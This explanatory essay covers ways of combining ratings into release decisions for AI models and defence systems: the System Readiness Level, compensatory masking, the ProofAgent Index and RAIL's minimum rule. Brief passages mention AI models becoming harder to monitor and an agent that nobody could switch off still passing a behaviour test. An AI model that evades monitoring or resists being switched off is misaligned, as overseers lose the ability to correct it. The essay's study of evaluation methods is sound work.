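A company that keeps such a commitment can fall behind its competitors. OpenAI says it lost ground by pausing training, and that it didn't know whether other laboratories were applying comparable standards. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, called for shared standards in a proposal that InfoCom reported on 1 December. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to exceed a set level of capability. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the standards and what governments would do.

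They suggest basing the levels mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, then:

perplexity = (*p₁* × *p₂* × … × *pₙ*)^(−1/*n*)

A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. They also wouldn't measure whether a model follows its instructions. The proposal partly allows for this, because at the first level companies would mainly have to show that they can still monitor their models, which had become harder with Astra according to OpenAI's own tests.

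## Combining dimensions into one score

OpenAI decided what to do with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra by having people weigh the models' capability, safeguards and conduct. A developer could instead set a formula that combines ratings of these dimensions into one score, and release only the models that score high enough. Several American defence programmes have used such a formula, and a software company has devised one for AI agents. In both formulas, high ratings can partly offset low ones, so a product can get a good score despite a serious weakness.

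### The case for one number

A single score is quick to read and makes products easy to compare. *System Readiness Level Update* (Forbes, 2009) argues that assessing several technologies soon becomes very complex without a systematic way to compare them. Ross wants one figure that shows managers where to spend money and keeps them from moving a system to its next stage too early.

A score can also make a company more accountable. If a company publishes its formula and its passing mark, outsiders can see when it releases a model that fell short.

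The best argument for a formula is probably that people combine the ratings anyway. A manager who receives four ratings still has to reach one decision, and usually weighs them without writing down how. In April 2025 OpenAI weighed favourable user ratings against its testers' unease without stating how much each counted. With a formula, the company would have had to decide in advance how much the unease counted, and others could have criticised that choice.

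### The System Readiness Level

A TRL rates one technology at a time, but many systems fail where technologies connect. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter partly because two technologies it had evaluated separately used different units. *A Systems Approach to Expanding the Technology Readiness Level within Defense Acquisition* (Sauser, Ramirez-Marquez and colleagues, 2009) uses this example to argue for rating the connections too.

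The Integration Readiness Level (IRL) scale has nine steps. At IRL 1, engineers have only identified an interface between two technologies. At IRL 3, the technologies can exchange data that both can interpret, and at IRL 6 they can also label the data with its units. At IRL 9, the connection has worked in real missions.

The **System Readiness Level** (SRL) combines the two kinds of rating in four steps.

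1. Divide every TRL and IRL by 9, so that they run up to 1. A component's connection with itself counts as 1, and a pair with no connection counts as 0.
2. For each component, multiply the TRL of every component by the IRL of its connection with this one, and add up the results.
3. Divide the total by the component's number of connections, including the one with itself.
4. Average the results for all the components.

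If *tⱼ* is the TRL of component *j* divided by 9, *rᵢⱼ* is the IRL between components *i* and *j* divided by 9, and *mᵢ* is the number of connections of component *i*, then:

- component score: *sᵢ* = (*rᵢ₁t₁* + *rᵢ₂t₂* + … + *rᵢₙtₙ*) / *mᵢ*
- system score: SRL = (*s₁* + *s₂* + … + *sₙ*) / *n*

Kujawski (2010), in *The trouble with the System Readiness Level (SRL) index*, gives a small example with three technologies at TRLs 9, 6 and 6. The connection between technologies 1 and 2 is at IRL 1, the one between 2 and 3 is at IRL 7, and technologies 1 and 3 have no connection. The scores are:

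- *s₁* = (1 + 0.11 × 0.67) / 2 = 0.54
- *s₂* = (0.11 × 1 + 0.67 + 0.78 × 0.67) / 3 = 0.43
- *s₃* = (0.78 × 0.67 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.59
- SRL = (0.54 + 0.43 + 0.59) / 3 = 0.52

Sauser and colleagues match ranges of the score to the phases of a defence programme.

| SRL | Phase |
| --- | --- |
| 0.10–0.39 | Refining the concept |
| 0.40–0.59 | Developing the technologies |
| 0.60–0.79 | Developing and demonstrating the system |
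| 0.80–0.89 | Production |
| 0.90–1.00 | Operation and support |

They took these ranges from trials of the formula on sample systems and were still checking them in the field. They had also changed how the formula treats missing connections. An earlier version counted them as fully mature, which raised the scores.

Their main example applies invented ratings to a US Navy system of 20 technologies that links unmanned vehicles and sensors to ships. The system scores 0.76, which places it in the development and demonstration phase. One technology has a TRL of 9, but its connections have an IRL of only 5, and its component score of 0.58 puts it a phase behind the rest. A list of TRLs would have shown it as finished. Sauser and colleagues find this lag in the component scores, and they advise managers to look at the whole spread of scores because nobody can evaluate a system from a single number.

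### How the average hides a broken connection

In the three-technology example, an IRL of 1 means that engineers have barely started on one of the two connections, but a manager who sees only the SRL of 0.52 can't tell this. When Kujawski adds a perfect connection between technologies 1 and 3, the SRL rises to 0.58. The component score of technology 3 rises to 0.73, although its own TRL of 6 converts to only 0.67. The formula makes technology 3 look more mature than it is because it is connected to a mature technology.

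Both totals still fall within technology development, so this manager would probably not move to production by mistake. The risk of such a mistake grows with the size of the system. Suppose ten components form a chain, all at TRL 9, with every connection at IRL 9 except the middle one, which is at IRL 1, so the two halves of the system can't exchange data. The components on either side of the break score (1 + 1 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.70 and the other eight score 1, so the SRL is 0.94, which the table classifies as ready for operation.

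Kujawski compares this to the ratings of mortgage pools before the financial crisis. If half the borrowers in a pool have a credit score of 550 and half have 680, the average is 615. A pool in which everyone has 615 has the same average but is far less likely to suffer huge losses.

He suggests two simpler measures. One is a table of how many technologies and connections are at each level. The other is the lowest TRL paired with the lowest IRL, which would be (6, 1) for his example and would make the problem immediately visible. He concedes that neither measure estimates how much time or money the remaining work will take.

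In *Analysis and Critique of the System Readiness Level*, Kujawski (2013) objects that several major defence programmes had adopted the score without enough scrutiny of its mathematics. Sauser told Kujawski in an email that the score "has been working well with all of our customers". Satisfied customers are weak evidence that a score predicts anything, but Kujawski's examples also don't show how often it misleads people in practice.

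McConkie, Mazzuchi and colleagues (2013) tried to repair the formula. In *Mathematical properties of System Readiness Levels*, they define four properties that an SRL ought to have, and discuss both ordinary matrix algebra and tropical algebra. One form of tropical algebra replaces addition with taking the smallest number. A score built this way can't hide a broken connection in an average, but a single very immature part can determine the whole system's score.

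### Why levels can't be averaged

The SRL formula adds and multiplies levels, but TRLs, IRLs and HRLs are ordinal scales, which only put levels in order. The example below averages a TRL and an HRL, then changes levels 3, 5, 6 and 9 to 1, 5, 6.5 and 9, which keeps them in the same order.

| | TRL and HRL | Average | Renumbered | New average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mature but hard to use | 9 and 3 | 6 | 9 and 1 | 5 |
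| Less mature but usable | 5 and 6 | 5.5 | 5 and 6.5 | 5.75 |

The mature product scores higher than the other with the usual numbers but lower with the new ones, even though neither product has changed. The usual numbers are no more correct than the new ones, because NASA and the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society defined what each level requires but not how far apart the levels are. Dividing everything by 9, as the SRL formula does, does not solve this problem.

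Sauser and colleagues acknowledge that their score treats ordered levels as quantities, and compare it to a student's grade average, which does the same with grades. Kujawski replies that a grade average doesn't multiply grades together. He adds that taking a sensor from TRL 5 to 7 may require a completely different effort from doing the same for a power system.

Using the lowest level as the score ranks the usable product first with either set of numbers, by 5 to 3 with the first set and 5 to 1 with the second. But this only works if a level means the same on both scales, so that HRL 5 is worse than TRL 6. That assumption is reasonable for HRLs and TRLs, because the HRL standard matches its levels to TRLs one for one. It is harder to justify when one of the ratings is for security or governance. Separate gates don't need the assumption, because each gate compares a product only with a minimum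 on the same scale.

### Two models and five results

Some ratings, such as the percentage of people who complete a task correctly, are better suited to arithmetic than levels are. Even then, the formula can determine which model scores higher. Suppose a company rates two models from 0 to 100. Model A gets 95 for engineering maturity, 30 for human factors, 90 for security and 85 for governance. Model B gets 70 for each.

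| Rule | Model A | Model B | Better result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic mean | 75 | 70 | A |
| Arithmetic mean with human factors counted twice | 66 | 70 | B |
| Geometric mean | 68.3 | 70 | B |
| Minimum rule | 30 | 70 | B |
| Floor of 50 on every dimension | Blocked | Passes | B |

The arithmetic mean adds the ratings and divides by four. Model A wins because its other ratings compensate for its 30 in human factors. If that rating counts twice, A's score becomes (95 + 2 × 30 + 90 + 85) / 5 = 66 and B wins.

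More generally, A's other three ratings average 90. If human factors has a share *w* of the total weight and the other dimensions split the rest equally, A's score is:

30*w* + 90(1 − *w*) = 90 − 60*w*

This equals B's 70 when *w* is one third. Two reasonable people could choose weights on either side of that figure. Someone who has already seen the ratings could choose a weight to get the result they want, so a company should set its weights before testing.

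The geometric mean multiplies the four ratings and takes the fourth root, which penalises a very low rating more heavily:

(95 × 30 × 90 × 85)^(1/4) ≈ 68.3

The penalty is modest. If A's human factors rating rose from 30 to 34, which is still poor, its geometric mean would be 70.5 and A would beat B.

The result also depends on where the scale starts. Reviewers often rate from 1 to 5, and if a company converts those ratings to percentages by dividing by 5, the lowest possible rating is 20. Moving the two models to a scale from 20 to 100 gives A ratings of 96, 44, 92 and 88, and gives B 76 on everything. A's geometric mean is now about 76.5, so A again scores higher than B. A geometric mean makes sense only if zero means none of the quality being rated, and it is hard to say what zero governance would be.

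#### Compensatory masking

With a weighted arithmetic mean, a system can get a higher total than another despite being worse on the dimension that matters most. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, calls this **compensatory masking** and proves that it can happen with any set of positive weights on two or more dimensions, so choosing better weights can't prevent it.

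Suppose every rating runs from 0 to 1, the weights sum to 1, and the critical dimension has weight *w*. System A scores 0 on the critical dimension and 1 on every other, so its total is 1 − *w*. System B scores *b* on every dimension, so its total is *b*. If 0 < *b* < 1 − *w*, A has the higher total even though B is better on the critical dimension.

With a weight of 25%, for example, A scores 0.75 and beats a system that scores 0.74 on everything. Raising the weight to 90% makes such cases rarer but doesn't rule them out, since A then scores 0.10 and still beats a system that scores 0.05 on everything.

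Geometric means have the same weakness in a milder form. A rating of 0 would bring the score to 0, but with four equal weights, ratings of 1, 1, 1 and 0.1 give a score of 0.56. A system rated 0.5 on every dimension would score lower, at 0.5.

The proof shows that masking is possible but doesn't show that it is common. Products that are good on one dimension may tend to be good on the others, and a mean would then usually pick the right one. But a release rule has to work for the exceptions too. Lonkar concludes that a combined score may be used to rank systems that have met every critical minimum, but not to decide whether they have met them. The paper is theoretical and concerns software that reads invoices and bank statements, but the proof applies to any weighted average.

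### The ProofAgent Index

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) proposes a single score for AI agents that limits how far a high result on one dimension can offset a low result on another. Bousetouane works for the firm behind the score and tested it with the firm's tool, ProofAgent Harness. The paper discloses this connection.

The ProofAgent Index has four dimensions, each rated from 0 to 100.

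- **Evaluation** (*E*) covers how the agent behaves in tests, including attempts to trick it.
- **Context** (*Q*) covers the quality of what surrounds the model, such as its instructions, reference material and guardrails.
- **Compliance** (*C*) covers evidence that the agent meets the relevant laws and rules.
- **Governance** (*G*) covers whether named people approve and monitor the agent and can return it to an earlier version.

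None of the four requires a trial with users, so an agent could get a high score even if the people who supervise it didn't understand its warnings.

The index is a weighted geometric mean of the ratings. With equal weights, which are the default, it is:

index = (*E* × *Q* × *C* × *G*)^(1/4)

In the experiments, any rating below 1 counts as 1. An agent needs 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready".

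Bousetouane accepts that a geometric mean only limits how far high scores can offset low ones, and so adds blocking rules. A prohibited use, a critical safety failure or a missing piece of mandatory compliance evidence caps the index at 64. If a whole dimension lacks evidence, the index stays under a cap until the team supplies it, so a company can't pass by leaving a dimension untested. The tool reports the score with and without the cap, so that a team can see whether a blocked agent is improving.

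#### What the validation found

Bousetouane tested twelve versions of an agent, one for each combination of two fields (healthcare and finance), three models of increasing capability and two set-ups. The basic set-up had weak instructions and few guardrails, while the fuller one had better instructions, reference material and governance. All three models came from Meta's Llama family, and none is a frontier model by the standards of 2026.

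For each version, the tool calculated the index from 25 exchanges designed to make the agent fail. It then used 10 different exchanges to decide whether the version passed or failed. The index was therefore tested on results that weren't used to calculate it, although the same tool produced both.

Eight versions failed and four passed, which makes 32 pairs of one passing and one failing version. Bousetouane measures the index by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen passing version scores higher than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. The passing version scored higher in 31 pairs and tied in the other, so the AUC is 31.5 / 32, or 0.98.

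The paper reports lower AUCs for simpler measures and presents this as evidence that all four dimensions help. But AUCs calculated from the paper's printed ratings for the twelve versions differ from the ones it reports.

| Measure | AUC in the paper | AUC from the printed ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation alone | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Context alone | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Arithmetic mean of all four | 0.94 | 0.97 |
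| Index without the blocking cap | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Index with the blocking cap | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The evaluation rating alone separates the versions that passed, all rated at least 96, from those that failed, all rated 52.04 or less. The blocking cap makes no difference because all six blocked versions already scored below 57. The experiment therefore gives no support for adding the other three dimensions, and it didn't test the blocking rules.

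It also doesn't show that the other dimensions are useless, because the final exchanges tested behaviour, which Evaluation also measures. An agent that nobody could switch off would have passed just as easily. To find out whether governance ratings are useful, somebody would have to follow agents in service and record how quickly their owners noticed and fixed problems.

The results also include a clear case of high scores compensating for a low one. The healthcare agent with the weakest model and the fuller set-up scored 52.04 on Evaluation and 92, 92 and 93 on the other dimensions. Its index was 80.00, and it failed. A finance agent with a better model had the same index and passed. Three versions were "ready with caveats", and two of them failed. A minimum Evaluation score of 60 would have stopped both. Bousetouane suggests that high-risk uses may need such a minimum.

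The paper's most useful finding is about the set-up rather than the index, and comes from a larger run of 10,000 exchanges. With the middle model, the share of exchanges with a fault fell from 49.79% in the basic set-up to 0.54% in the fuller one, but with the weakest model it fell only from 98.44% to 52.13%. These rates come from deliberate traps, so ordinary use should produce fewer faults. The fuller set-up changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which helped.

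### A minimum rule with caps

Under a minimum rule, a high score on one dimension cannot make up for a low score on another. MLTRL, the machine learning version of the TRL scale, uses such a rule for components, and the AIRL framework for national security sets minimums on its dimensions. RAIL, the automatic rating system by Vasquez and colleagues, applies a minimum rule to written descriptions of AI projects.

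RAIL uses several language models with separate jobs. One reads the description and proposes a level from 1 to 9, based on the most realistic setting in which the project has worked. Six others each check one subject:

- the definition of the task
- access to data
- the quality of the data
- the legality of using it
- expert knowledge
- the choice and testing of the algorithm

Each of the six returns a cap of 9, 6 or 4, where 9 means no restriction, and has to quote the passage that justifies a lower cap. Ordinary program code then takes the lowest number:

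level = min(*ℓ*, *c₁*, …, *c₆*, *ρ*)

Here *ℓ* is the proposed level and *c₁* to *c₆* are the six caps. The last term, *ρ*, is 7 if the product is in a regulated field and has no stated certification, and 9 otherwise. A final model, the "chief expert", reviews the result and may lower it but not raise it.

Vasquez and colleagues separated the jobs because a single model tended to let impressive results outweigh a stated problem, whereas program code applies a cap regardless of other results. In their test on ten graduate theses, a single model gave a tomato-detection project level 5. RAIL's data-quality model found a statement that the validation data were unbalanced, and the project dropped to 4. For another thesis, the first model proposed level 7 because the software was publicly available online, and a cap lowered it to 4.

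RAIL's levels averaged 4.5, compared with 4.7 for a single model using the same scale. Nobody had rated the theses independently, so RAIL's lower levels may be more accurate or just more cautious. RAIL also took about six times as long per thesis, but 131 seconds is a short time for a release decision.

Before using RAIL as a gate, a company would need to change how it handles unreadable answers. If one of the six models returns an unreadable answer, the program treats it as a 9, so a software fault removes a possible cap. That avoids unfair penalties when sorting research projects, but for a release, an unreadable answer should stop the process until somebody repeats the check.

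### Disagreement among raters

A rating on one dimension may already be an average of several people's opinions, so combining dimensions often means averaging a second time. Wang (2026), in *Whose readiness counts?*, measured how much this averaging can hide. In an online survey, 982 people gave 15,200 ratings, from 1 to 5, of how prepared "the community" was for 17 challenges in AI and robotics.

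Humanoid housekeepers got an average rating of 2.89, which suggests moderate readiness. But the standard deviation, a measure of how far ratings typically lie from their average, was 1.26, so many people must have chosen ratings near the ends of the scale. The standard deviation was above 1 for all 17 challenges.

Wang then divided the variation in the ratings by source. Differences between the challenges accounted for only 7.3%. Another 32.7% came from some people giving consistently higher ratings than others. The remaining 60.0% combined people's reactions to particular challenges with random error, which Wang couldn't separate because each person rated each challenge only once.

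The choice of raters could affect a score more than what they rated. Computer scientists rated readiness in manufacturing 0.55 points higher than people with non-technical backgrounds did. That difference is larger than the 0.47-point gap between the average ratings for manufacturing, the highest of the five groups of challenges, and hospitality, the lowest. Engineers rated manufacturing almost the same as non-technical people did.

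The companion paper *Ready for What?* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2026) found that averaging can also hide a relationship. When people rated a challenge one point more complex than they usually did, they rated readiness for it about 0.21 points lower. This link did not appear in comparisons between people's average ratings.

These were members of the public giving impressions. Professional reviewers with test results would probably agree more, but the problem can arise on any panel. If ten reviewers rate a model's human factors from 1 to 5, the average is 3 whether all of them choose 3 or five choose 1 and five choose 5. In the second case, half the panel may have found a serious fault that the other half missed. The company should ask reviewers why they disagree before averaging their scores.

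Engineers can also make the final score reflect uncertainty in the ratings. *Monte Carlo Simulation Approach for System Readiness Level Estimation* points out that earlier SRL calculations used fixed ratings, which involve much subjective judgement. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats the calculation many times with ratings drawn from a plausible range, producing a range of scores. This range is less misleading than a single score of 0.52, but it doesn't show what the raters disagreed about.

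### Where gates and minimum rules go wrong

A gate's exact cut-off is usually arbitrary. With a floor of 50, a model that scores 51 on every dimension passes, while a model that scores 49 for human factors and 95 for everything else fails. Few people would be confident that the first model was safer. A fixed cut-off also gives staff a reason to argue for raising a 49 to a 50, especially when a launch depends on it.

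The minimum rule ignores every rating except the lowest. Model A would score 30 even if its other ratings fell to 35, and its team could spend months improving security without changing the score. This is one reason to report the full profile as well.

Gates and minimum rules are also sensitive to errors in a single rating. Suppose a model deserves to pass six gates, and each has an independent 5% chance of blocking it by mistake. The chance that at least one does so is:

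1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%

A minimum rule has a similar bias. If a model deserves 70 on four dimensions, and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 5, the lowest rating will be about 65 on average. Adding dimensions would lower it further, so a company that starts checking something new may see its scores fall even though its models haven't changed. An average is less sensitive to these errors because some of them cancel.

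Retesting helps with random errors. If a model fails one gate narrowly, a second panel that doesn't know the first result could rate it again. The company would have to retest narrow passes as well, or it would correct only the mistakes that delay a launch.

For gates based on error rates, Lonkar recommends comparing the limit with the upper end of the plausible range instead of the observed rate. If the limit is one fault in 1,000 cases, passing a single gate at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 faultless cases, as in the loitering munition example. But passing four such gates separately doesn't give 95% confidence that all four limits hold. To get that, a developer could divide the 5% chance of error equally among the gates, and would then need about 4,380 faultless cases for each.

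This method will hold back some good models because their developers haven't tested them enough. Developers can fix that by running more tests, which is easier when the test is an automated check than when it is a trial with patients. Lonkar would not let them relax the cut-off instead.
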